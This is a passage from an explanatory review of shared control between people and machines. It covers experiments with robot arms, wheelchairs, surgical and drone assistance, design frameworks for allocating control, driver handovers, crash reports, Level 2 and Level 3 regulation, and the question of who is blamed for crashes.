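Participants in an experiment also use the system they are given, but owners can turn it off. If guiding forces prevented 20% of a certain kind of crash but annoyed half of drivers into disabling them, the forces would prevent only about 10%, assuming both halves would otherwise crash equally often. Some cars already on sale use such forces for lane-keeping assistance, so researchers could follow owners for a year and record when they switch it off, how fast they drive with it, and how they react when it makes a mistake. The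 researchers would need to compare these owners with drivers of cars that steer themselves using the same sensors and software.

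## What has shared control achieved with robots?

Drivers can steer a car well without help, so guiding forces help little on an ordinary road. Many robots are much harder to control by hand. Placing a robot arm's hand takes six numbers, three for position and three for angle, and a typical joystick controls only two at a time. The operator presses a button to switch from moving the hand across the table to raising it, and presses again to turn the wrist. Even on simple tasks, people spend much of their time switching between these modes, according to *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*.

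A robot arm can also usually stop while the operator thinks, so a disagreement between person and machine causes delay but rarely hurts anyone. These are good conditions for shared control. Roboticists usually call it "shared autonomy" and use the term more loosely than Abbink and colleagues would.

### Picking up food with a robot arm

Few experiments compare shared control with both the person alone and the machine alone. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes one that did. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the results of 22. Each person used a joystick to line up a fork, held by a commercial assistive arm, above one of three pieces of food. They had five tries with each of four methods:

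- With direct control, the person did all the steering.
- With blending, based on Dragan and Srinivasa's method, the software helped once it was confident which piece the person wanted.
- With continuous assistance, the software helped from the start, moving towards all the pieces in proportion to how likely each was to be the target.
- With full autonomy, the robot chose a piece and lined up the fork by itself.

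Continuous assistance, a form of shared control, had the highest average success rate. It was significantly more successful and faster than direct control by the person alone, and needed less joystick movement. Full autonomy was faster still but slightly less successful, though the difference in success could be due to chance.

Blending did little better than direct control. The software could not confidently identify the target 69% of the time, and the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the beginning. Continuous assistance could help with that part because the fork had to point downwards no matter which piece the person wanted.

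The person could still help at the end, because the robot's estimate of the food's position could be slightly off. Some people corrected the error, although the software tended to pull the fork back to the wrong spot.

### Assistance learned from data

The researchers in the feeding experiment wrote the rules for assistance by hand. Newer systems learn them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, used a vision-language-action model, which is trained on recordings of robots at work and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models can fail when objects are somewhere unfamiliar. In SAPS, the model controls the arm until the person moves the gamepad's stick, and then one of three rules applies. With takeover, the person's command replaces the model's. With equal blending, each gets half of the control. With agreement-based blending, the model's share depends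 on the angle θ between the two commands:

model's share = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The model gets 99.8% of the control when both commands point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles, and 0.2% when they are opposite.

Zhou and colleagues tested these rules with 14 people in simulation and 13 of them on a real arm. The tasks on the real arm were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup, which the participants watched through a webcam.

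| | Model alone | Person alone | Agreement-based | Equal blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Success on the real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Workload on the real arm (0 to 100) | None | 53.8 | 41.2 | 38.5 | 36.2 |

On the real arm, all three combinations were significantly more successful than either the person or the model alone, and people were active less than half the time. The model alone was a weak baseline, though, since it failed eleven times out of twelve.

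Takeover is really traded control with very quick handovers, because only one party moves the arm at any moment. It may have outperformed the two kinds of blending by chance, but the benefit evidently did not depend on mixing the commands. These handovers avoid most of the problems of motorway handovers because the operator is already watching, has both hands on the gamepad and can give control back by letting go of the stick.

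Equal blending gave no improvement in simulation. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one task required a long movement opposite to the model's, so the two commands tended to cancel out. *Assistron* (2026) also reports that simple blending can become ineffective when the model's movements conflict with the user's command. Its alternative considers the whole range of movements the model might make. In a test on one task, putting a grape in a drawer, this method assisted more consistently.

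The person adds less when the model is already competent. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, the model alone completed all five steps of a sequence in 19 of 30 runs. With an expert correcting it under the agreement-based rule, it completed them in 23, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained software that only adds a correction to each of the operator's commands, rather than a model that can do the whole task. The software learned by trial and error in simulation, where a stand-in for the operator replayed segments from less than five minutes of recorded human control. They then tested it on real assembly tasks with clearances of under a millimetre. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. The corrections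 raised success rates, by up to 30% for the nuts, generally shortened completion times and lowered reported workload. The user study did not test the robot working alone, so it shows only an advantage over operators working without assistance.

Skilled operators may have less to gain. In simulation, Sha and colleagues scored artificial operators out of 1 on how far they got with each task. On peg insertion, the corrections raised the score of the artificial operator used in training from 0.85 to 0.99, but lowered that of a near-optimal operator from 0.99 to 0.93. On the harder nut task, both improved. Unlike people, the operator used in training doesn't change its behaviour when it gets help.

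The assisted operators produced better recordings for training robots. A robot trained on these recordings inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts, while one trained on the same number of successful recordings from unassisted operators never succeeded. Shared control could therefore help produce training data for robots that rely less on shared control.

### Preventing collisions with a powered wheelchair

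A wheelchair user can usually steer well enough but may still hit a door frame or a person. In *SWADAPT1*, Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021) tested a module that measures the distance to nearby obstacles and adjusts the joystick command. The wheelchair stops about 15 cm from an obstacle straight ahead and steers around one it approaches at an angle. It also stops whenever the user lets go of the joystick.

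The 23 participants all used powered wheelchairs in daily life. They drove each of three circuits three times with the module on and three times with it off, without knowing whether it was on. With the module on, the average number of collisions on the hardest circuit fell from 2.0 to 0.65, and the share of participants who had a collision there fell from 61% to 39%. On the easier circuits, the module made no significant difference.

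According to the abstract, the module did not reduce speed, but the hardest circuit took 178.8 seconds with help and 173.5 without, a significant difference of 3%. Having two-thirds fewer collisions was worth the small delay. Workload and satisfaction did not change significantly.

Some people did worse with the module on, which the averages don't show. On the hardest circuit, eleven people had fewer collisions with it, seven had the same number and five had more. Four of those five had no collisions without it. This may be ordinary variation between runs, or the corrections may have disturbed drivers who were already managing well. For ethical reasons, Leblong and colleagues excluded people who had difficulty driving safely, so the people most likely to need the module have yet to try it. The experiment also did not include a self-driving wheelchair.

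### Surgical robots that limit where the surgeon can cut

Some robots for knee surgery let the surgeon decide how to move the cutting tool within a planned region. Robot arms prevent cuts outside that region by resisting the surgeon's hand at its edge, while handheld versions retract or stop the tool.

Cobb and colleagues tested this kind of boundary in a 2006 randomised trial of 27 patients having partial knee replacements. Every knee in the robot group ended up within two degrees of the planned leg alignment, compared with 40% in the conventional group, where surgeons operated without the robot. The operations took longer with the robot.

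Later evidence on complete knee replacements is less clear. *Prosthetic orientation, limb alignment, and soft tissue balance* compared a conventional group with 35 patients whose surgeons used a handheld robot. Legs in the robot group were on average 0.1° from straight, against 1.3° in the conventional group, but surgeons have traditionally accepted a deviation of about 3°, and the study was not randomised. Adamska, Modzelewski and colleagues (2023) randomised their patients in *Robotic-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty Utilizing NAVIO, CORI Imageless Systems and Manual TKA*, and concluded that two robotic systems and manual surgery all restored the rotation of the thigh bone accurately.

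It is also uncertain whether patients notice the difference. *Robotic-arm assisted total knee arthroplasty is associated with improved accuracy* (Zhang, Ndou and colleagues, 2021), a review of 16 studies, links robotic arms to greater accuracy and better patient-reported results. But *Comparative Clinical Outcomes of Robotic-Assisted and Conventional Total Knee Arthroplasty* found early improvements too small to matter clinically, and no significant difference in function, complications or satisfaction after a year.

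These robots also help surgeons measure the joint and plan the cuts, so the boundary may not account for all of the gain in accuracy. A trial could separate these effects by giving every surgeon the same plan and switching the boundary on for only half of the operations. None of these studies included a robot that cut by itself.

### Drones and ground robots

An operator using a robot to search a damaged building or inspect a pipeline has to steer it with only a narrow camera view. There are few good experiments on shared control in real searches and inspections, but researchers have tested parts of the job.

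Landing a drone is difficult because the pilot has to judge its distance from the ground. Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023), in *Reinforcement learning for shared autonomy drone landings*, asked 28 people to land a real drone on one of several platforms that were hard to see properly. A learned assistant raised their success rate from 51.4% to 98.2%. The assistant couldn't have done the same job alone, because only the pilot knew which platform to land on.

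*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and traded control of a self-driving telepresence robot, which lets a person move around a distant place. With shared control, users influenced the robot's path as it drove. With traded control, they switched between driving it themselves and leaving it to the automation. In two studies with 20 people each, shared control was no less efficient than traded control, but didn't significantly reduce workload. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the result resembles the one for the robot arm, where quick switching did at least as well as mixing commands.

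### When people prefer the slower method

In the feeding experiment, people felt less in control with each increase in the robot's help, from direct control through blending and continuous assistance to full autonomy. On average they ranked direct control above full autonomy, even though direct control was slower, less successful and more work. The difference in ranking could be due to chance, but the same pattern appears elsewhere.

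The researchers had also asked ten people with experience in robotics to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. Continuous assistance was faster than blending and required less input, but people felt less in control and tended to prefer blending. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Those who liked continuous assistance let the robot do most of the moving and corrected it only when necessary. Those who preferred blending often opposed the robot's movements, apparently because they would have moved the arm differently.

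People seem to value assistance more when the task is hard. Picking up a cup is easy enough that help saves little, but lining up the fork was hard, and people significantly preferred continuous assistance to blending for that task. In SAPS, people controlling the real arm alone succeeded only about a third of the time, and none of the 13 participants ranked direct control first.

Zhou and colleagues found the reverse when they tested a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia at home, who had long experience operating robot arms. Shared methods cut his times on the real arm by 15.5% with the same success rate, but he rated the workload higher for the other methods (36.7 to 44.2) than for direct control (27.5), and ranked direct control first. This may partly reflect habit, since he had no training with the new methods.

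Novelty can't be the whole explanation, however. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries who used both manual control and full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. This comparison is better evidence about losing control completely than about sharing it.

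People also object when the robot chooses the goal, and speed doesn't help if it chooses the wrong one. In the feeding experiment, the fully autonomous robot chose the piece of food, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

People may also rate the machine more harshly than they rate themselves. Five of the eight people who experienced a failure with full autonomy commented on the algorithm's failure. Of the 19 who failed at least once with direct control, only two mentioned their own performance. Others said the system had not done what they intended. One blamed the joystick, and another blamed their viewing angle. When people shared control, they did not blame the system for failures in this way.

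Practice can help users benefit from shared control. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), average times were lower with shared control on two of three household tasks, but higher on the third, where the user had practised the automatic alignment only once.

Someone who uses a robotic arm to eat may find that feeling independent is worth ten extra seconds. There is less reason to follow the user's preference when the user is a surgeon or driver, because somebody else bears part of the risk.

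### What a delay changes

All the arms in these experiments were close to their operators. In SAPS, a command took about 0.015 seconds to reach the real arm. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so if an operator uses a sound link to control an underwater robot 1,500 metres away, a command takes one second to arrive and its effect takes another second to appear on the screen. If the robot's hand is moving at 5 cm/s and the operator orders it to stop the instant they see it reach an object, the hand will have moved another 10 cm by the time the command arrives.

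The safe way to control a robot directly over a delayed link is to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make the next one. If a grasp takes eight one-second movements and the round-trip delay is T seconds, direct control takes 8 × (1 + T) seconds.

Suppose that with shared control, the operator makes the first three movements and software on the robot makes the last five without waiting for the link. This takes 3 × (1 + T) + 5 seconds. With supervised control, the operator spends one second selecting the object and the robot does everything else, so the task takes 9 + T seconds if the robot succeeds. If it fails half the time and has to start again, the average time doubles.

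| Round-trip delay | Direct | Shared | Supervised, always succeeds | Supervised, succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 s | 8 s | 9 s | 18 s |
| 0.2 s | 9.6 s | 8.6 s | 9.2 s | 18.4 s |
| 2 s | 24 s | 14 s | 11 s | 22 s |
| 10 s | 88 s | 38 s | 19 s | 38 s |

In an example with invented numbers, where failures are assumed to do no harm, supervised control becomes faster than shared control once the delay exceeds half a second if the robot is reliable, but only beyond ten seconds if it fails half the time. The choice therefore depends on the robot's reliability as well as the delay. A longer delay is a reason to give the robot more of the task, but only as much as it can do reliably. Remote assistance for driverless taxis relies on the same principle.

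Delay also creates a problem specific to shared control. The operator may see the hand drifting left and push right, although the software on the robot has already corrected the drift. The two corrections add up, and the hand goes too far. If the software guides the operator through forces on the stick, those forces can also arrive late and push the wrong way.

Sha and colleagues simulated a slow operator by repeating the previous command 80% of the time. On the nut task, this lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.49 without the learned corrections and from 0.74 to 0.65 with them. The corrections raised the scores with and without the lag, but the lag still lowered the score by almost as much. The simulated operator always had up-to-date information, so a real communication delay could be worse.

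### Are people and machines usually better together?

Across many kinds of work, people and AI together have so far not outperformed, on average, the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results.

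| Result | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |

People working with an AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The main exception was tasks that people did better than the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same kind of help, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews scored 69%, compared with 55% on their own and 73% for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also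 better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The pattern has continued into the era of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found from 171 results that people and AI working together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the work did better. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks, so errors may remain.

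These findings only partly apply to robots. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision, which isn't shared control by the strict definition. The experiments used images, text, numbers and video, and the analysis had no category for physical control. A person who accepts a wrong diagnosis may get no further information, but someone steering a robot arm sees each movement and can correct it before the task ends. The analysis also left out work that the person or the AI couldn't do alone, such as landing a drone on a platform that only the pilot has chosen.

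If a robot can work alone, shared control should still be compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the robot. Much of the evidence from robots lacks this comparison, because Leblong and colleagues, the surgical studies and the user study by Sha and colleagues compared shared control only with people who had less help or none. People using the average decision aid also do better than people working unaided.

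The two robot experiments that also tested the machine alone fit the pattern in the meta-analysis. In SAPS, people were better than the model, and the combination beat both. In the feeding experiment, the robot was faster than people, and every method that kept them involved was slower than the robot alone. Automatic emergency steering in cars gave a similar result. Drivers who shared control spoiled some manoeuvres that the automation would have completed correctly.

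## How should a designer choose between handover, shared control and the machine acting alone?

A designer usually has to decide who controls what before anyone has tested the person, the machine and the two together. Abbink and de Winter's debate ends with Petermeijer's proposal for how to decide. He thinks neither shared nor traded control is better in general, and that the choice depends on the surroundings.

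### Petermeijer's proposal

In a simple, structured setting, the machine can predict when it will reach its limits and request a takeover early. Drivers make few mistakes when they have plenty of time, so Petermeijer prefers traded control there, as long as the car can also bring itself to safety. Where the machine's limits are poorly defined and the surroundings change quickly, the request may come too late or not at all. He prefers shared control here because a driver who is already steering can correct the machine at once.

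De Winter and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical curves that plot performance against the complexity of the surroundings. Manual driving is worst in the simplest and most complex surroundings, because drivers get drowsy on empty roads and overloaded in dense traffic. Traded control beats manual driving only in simple surroundings, while shared control also does so in moderately complex ones. In a city centre with mixed traffic, the driver has to switch off the assistance and drive alone. They expect traded control to beat manual driving in more complex surroundings as the technology improves.

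The proposal is unclear about city driving. Its text recommends shared control, or traded control with the driver's hands near the wheel, but its curves show shared control failing in city centres.

"Complexity" also combines several things that can vary independently. Waymo's cars have a strong safety record on complex city streets, yet they failed to recognise closed lanes on freeways, where driving is simpler. A designer could therefore ask how much warning the machine can give, whether it can recognise its own limits, and whether it can stop safely, instead of asking about complexity.

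### Which parts of the job to automate

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree. At the roadworks, for example, a car could detect the cones and work out which lane is closing, then leave the driver to choose a gap and steer into it.

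The designer proposes a degree of automation for each function and then checks how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. If these effects are acceptable, the designer checks how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong action would be. A high degree of automation makes sense when the side effects on people are small, the automation is reliable and mistakes have minor consequences. Automatic emergency braking does well on these criteria because nobody relies on it in ordinary driving, an imminent collision is fairly easy to recognise, and not braking would guarantee a crash.

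The designer still has to weigh the model's criteria against each other. It also helps to know whether the person can do what the design requires. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* treats this as crucial whenever safety depends on an operator's behaviour. A design that needs somebody to stay vigilant for hours fails this check, however reliable the software is.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to do the weighing for one decision, whether a person or a machine should respond to a possible failure. If we leave out the benefits of correct decisions, the rule is to choose whichever has the lower expected cost:

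expected cost = p × m × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × f × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the probability of a real failure, m is the share of failures missed, and f is the share of harmless situations treated as failures.

Suppose a car meets 100,000 situations, of which 100 are real hazards, and that missing a hazard costs 50 times as much as braking for nothing. The numbers in this table are invented:

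| Who responds | Hazards missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with enough time | 8 | 10 | 410 |
| Machine | 2 | 500 | 600 |
| Machine with fewer false alarms | 2 | 200 | 300 |
| Person with too little time | 50 | 10 | 2,510 |

The first machine misses a quarter as many hazards as the person but is still the worse choice, because hazards are so rare that even a 0.5% false-alarm rate produces 500 false alarms. When the person has too little time, either machine is better. Inagaki reached a similar conclusion in 1999, according to a chapter by Parasuraman and Byrne in a 2002 Taylor & Francis aviation psychology textbook. In his model, the automation takes control whenever the person can't respond effectively in the time available, as when an engine fails just before an aircraft reaches the speed by which the crew must decide whether to abandon take-off.

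### Does better automation make its failures worse?

Under these criteria, reliability is a reason to automate more, but it also affects the person. Wickens and colleagues (2020) describe the hypothesis that the better automation performs in routine conditions, the worse the consequences when it fails. They call it the lumberjack hypothesis, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

Two experiments offer some support for this. In a 2018 study by Radlmayr and colleagues, described by de Winter and colleagues, drivers who had used perfectly reliable automation came closer to a collision when taking over than those whose automation had worked only half the time. They braked later, perhaps because they expected the car to handle the situation. In the 1993 flight experiment, people missed far more faults when the automation was consistently reliable.

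People and machines tend to fail differently. Paul Fitts observed in 1951 that overloaded telephone operators still connected most calls, whereas automatic exchanges sometimes broke down completely. A person who takes over from a machine that fails this way suddenly has to do the whole job.

The evidence from complex workplaces is less favourable. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions don't match what researchers see in real life. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations. Most of the driving evidence comes from such situations, so a designer should test for the risk the lumberjack hypothesis describes rather than assume it always holds.

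Even if it is true, more reliable automation can still be safer overall. Safety depends on the number of failures multiplied by the share that people miss. Suppose drivers miss 18% of failures when they are wary and 67% once they trust the system, the same figures as in the flight experiment.

| Failures in 10,000 hours | Share missed | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 67% | 3.4 |
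| 1 | 67% | 0.7 |

Halving the failures makes things worse here, because the drivers' trust grows faster than the system improves. Failures would have to become at least 3.7 times rarer before the total fell. Real drivers wouldn't switch so abruptly from wary to trusting, but the example shows why moderately reliable automation can be the most dangerous to supervise.

### A motorway, a city street and the seabed

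On a motorway, a conditional handover is a reasonable choice if the car can see far enough. Suppose it gives the driver ten seconds at constant speed and then, if nobody responds, brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s². To stop before the hazard, it must detect it from this far away:

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Stopping distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
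| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A car that recognises roadworks at about 200 metres can offer a proper handover at 60 km/h but not at 130 km/h. This helps explain why Mercedes-Benz limited its first Level 3 system to 60 km/h. De Winter and colleagues say that limit allowed the car to request a takeover ten seconds in advance. At higher speeds, the car needs better sensors, a map, or warnings from other vehicles. Otherwise, it has to start slowing before the driver responds.

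Sensor range doesn't help if the car fails to recognise the hazard. If a manufacturer can't show that its car will recognise closed lanes and stationary vehicles, the driver has to watch the road, and keeping them steering is then safer than asking them to supervise. Shared control fits this case, though evidence that it keeps people attentive over months is limited.

In a city, there can be too little time for any handover. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches them in 1.4 seconds. An emergency stop takes 12 metres, so braking has to start within 0.6 seconds. Even a driver who was steering all along would probably react too late, but a computer with a clear view can brake in time. The machine therefore has to act alone in the last second, whichever arrangement the car uses for the rest of the drive.

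For that remaining time, Petermeijer's alternative of keeping the hands near the wheel looks weak, because some supervising drivers in the track experiment by Victor and colleagues hit an object even with their hands on the wheel. A private car with limited automation would do better to share the steering or leave it to the driver. Waymo's record supports removing the driver where a company can restrict its cars to areas they handle well and provide remote assistance, but not where a car still needs a driver to take over.

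A robot inspecting a pipeline on the seabed can often hold its position while the operator works out what has happened, so a handover that takes a minute may do no harm beyond the delay. The operator can choose which valve to inspect and let the robot make the movements, especially over a slow link. Turning the valve is riskier, because a mistake has much worse consequences and waiting may not undo it. The operator should therefore approve that step, even if the robot is usually right.

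If the link fails, the robot needs a safe action it can take on its own, and holding position is often good enough. The choice is harder for a drone in flight, because hovering drains its battery and landing immediately could hit someone.

### What if nobody responds?

The right minimal risk manoeuvre depends on whether the driver or the machine has the problem. If the driver has fallen asleep but the sensors are working, the car may be able to reach the hard shoulder or the next exit at low speed, and a design that always stops in its lane rules out that option. If the car requested the takeover because it can no longer see the lanes, changing lanes could be more dangerous than stopping where it is.

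Stopping in a live lane shifts danger to the people behind. If 600 vehicles an hour use the lane, 100 drivers approach the stationary car in ten minutes. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing to avoid it, the chance of a crash is about 1%, which is high for a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Some of those drivers may be relying on driver assistance that is bad at detecting stationary vehicles, like that in the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

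Stopping on a freeway can be fatal, as two crashes in the US in October 2025 show. On 6 October, a lorry clipped a Tesla that was stationary in the centre lane of a Florida freeway and pushed it into another lorry. On 31 October, at about three in the morning, a pickup hit a Tesla from behind on an Arizona freeway. Both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to the US regulator, which list a driver assistance system as "verified engaged" and the cars as travelling at 0 mph. This does not show why the cars stopped.

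Tesla withheld the description of each crash, the software version and whether the system was meant for that road. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* explains that we therefore can't tell whether the drivers were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. The cars may have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because the drivers were asleep or ill. The reporting rule covers any crash in which assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, so the reports alone don't show that the system stopped the cars.

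The design response depends on why the cars stopped. If they braked for nothing, that was a false alarm, and the remedy would be better detection. If they stopped because drivers were unresponsive, the software may have worked as intended, and designers would have to decide whether a car should stop there.

A car also has to notice when its driver isn't responding. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If his account is right, the driver monitoring and the detection of the closure both failed, and the car kept going when it should have started a minimal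 risk manoeuvre.

### What regulators allow and carmakers sell

The United Nations has separate rules for cars that drivers must supervise and cars that let them look away. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance at Level 2, while UN Regulation 157 covers the motorway system described earlier. S&P Global, a market research company, compared them in a 2026 analysis:

| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
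|---|---|---|
| Driver's job | Supervise throughout, with constant monitoring by the car | Take over when asked |
| What the car may do | Steer hands-free on motorways and start lane changes itself | Drive itself at up to 130 km/h, including lane changes |
| Who is liable while it is on | Driver | Manufacturer |
| Legal hurdles after approval | Few | Each country must adopt the rules into its own law |

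By then, only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had adopted the Level 3 rules. China prohibits hands-free driving at both levels, and the US has never formally prohibited it.

The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026. Popa reports that the regulator kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. As a result, outsiders can't check how it judged the main question about human behaviour, which is whether owners will keep supervising the system when they seldom have to intervene.

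The two German companies that sold Level 3 cars withdrew them. In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements, and it began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The system worked at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic, and later at up to 95 km/h. American buyers could use it only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), on certain stretches of freeway in California and Nevada. They paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

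Mercedes-Benz left the system out of its updated S-Class and EQS in 2026, citing weak demand and high production costs. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, later admitted that the system had come too early and had offered customers too little because it worked only in narrow conditions. The company had ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the laser sensors and later went bankrupt. BMW dropped its own Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make the technology profitable.

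These reasons are commercial, so the withdrawals are not evidence that the handovers were unsafe. They do show a conflict between safety and sales. Limiting the system to low speeds and good weather gave the driver more time and made the software's job easier, but it meant customers could seldom use what they had paid for.

Both companies are now promoting Level 2 systems that work in more places. BMW's assistant drives hands-free on motorways at up to 130 km/h and lets the driver confirm a lane change by looking. The Mercedes-Benz system also handles junctions and traffic lights in cities, and the company plans to take orders in Germany in the first half of 2027. S&P Global expects such systems to spread much faster than Level 3 between 2026 and 2030.

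This direction is a concern from a human factors point of view, because the car does more of the driving while the driver still has to watch all of it. If the lumberjack hypothesis holds, drivers will watch less carefully as the systems improve. However, the driver is never expected to take over while absorbed in a film.

Mercedes-Benz says it is developing a new Level 3 system, MB.Drive Pilot, that would work at speeds of up to 130 km/h and in a wider range of weather than its predecessor. A spokesperson quoted by Jacobs expected a more useful system within two or three years. In October 2026, Burzer called it a possible step in the coming years but gave no date. He expects Level 4 in the company's private cars only after 2030.

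### Who gets the blame?

The shift in liability between Levels 2 and 3 is clear while the system is driving normally, but less clear during a handover. Suppose a Level 3 driver takes control eight seconds after a takeover request and swerves into a lorry. The driver made the last mistake, but the manufacturer decided how much warning to give. A court would need to know what the driver could reasonably have done in the time available.

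The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person nearest to the controls can absorb the blame for a failure they could do little about, which protects the technology and its makers. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame, but Uber's decisions had made the car's safety depend heavily on her.

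The public seems inclined to blame the driver as well. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people to read one of five versions of a scenario in which a partially automated car suddenly requested a takeover and crashed when the driver failed to respond. In one version the driver was paying attention. In the other four, the driver was distracted either briefly or for longer, and either deliberately, such as by reading the news, or by a wandering mind.

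On a 100-point scale, participants held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They recognised that distracted drivers were less aware and less able to take over, but didn't shift any blame to the manufacturer as a result. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read, and blamed an attentive driver only about 10 points less than a distracted one.

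Beckers and colleagues, who include Abbink, argue that responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control the outcome. But people can be to blame for losing that ability. We blame drunk drivers for getting drunk, even though they then have little ability to avoid a crash. The same reasoning applies to a driver who picks up a phone, but not to one who was watching the road and had too little time to react. The experiment is also limited, because the crashes were hypothetical and 201 of the 250 participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car.

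A public argument over blame can begin before investigators have established much. Three days after the crash in Katy, Texas, a Tesla vice president posted that the driver "manually overrode self-driving", as Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) recounts. The preliminary federal findings later supported this claim. Blaming one party doesn't have to excuse the other, and the victim's family sued both the driver and Tesla, Campbell reports.

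A good argument for keeping the driver responsible is that someone who expects to answer for a crash has a reason to stay attentive. De Winter and colleagues found that motivated drivers can be more aware of the traffic with automation than without it. Many participants in the blame study reasoned similarly, saying that drivers who choose a car with automation know they have to supervise it. If the manufacturer always paid, some drivers might take less care.

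But many drivers seem to look away even when they remain responsible for driving. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares news reports of crashes from 2015 to 2025. Distraction contributed to 28.7% of the crashes with low-level automation and 9.8% of the others. The difference doesn't show that automation causes distraction, because journalists may be more likely to mention distraction when a car has automation, and distractible people may be more likely to use it.

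The threat of blame can discourage a driver from picking up a phone or drinking, but it can't make anyone react in half a second or notice a fault that gives no sign. Beckers and colleagues cite legal scholars who, taking the driver's state into account, want manufacturers to bear part of the liability. One way to divide it would be to make drivers liable for failing to do what they could have done, and manufacturers liable when their designs required more than that. Manufacturers would then have a financial reason to give earlier warnings or restrict where a Level 2 system works, as they already do at Level 3.
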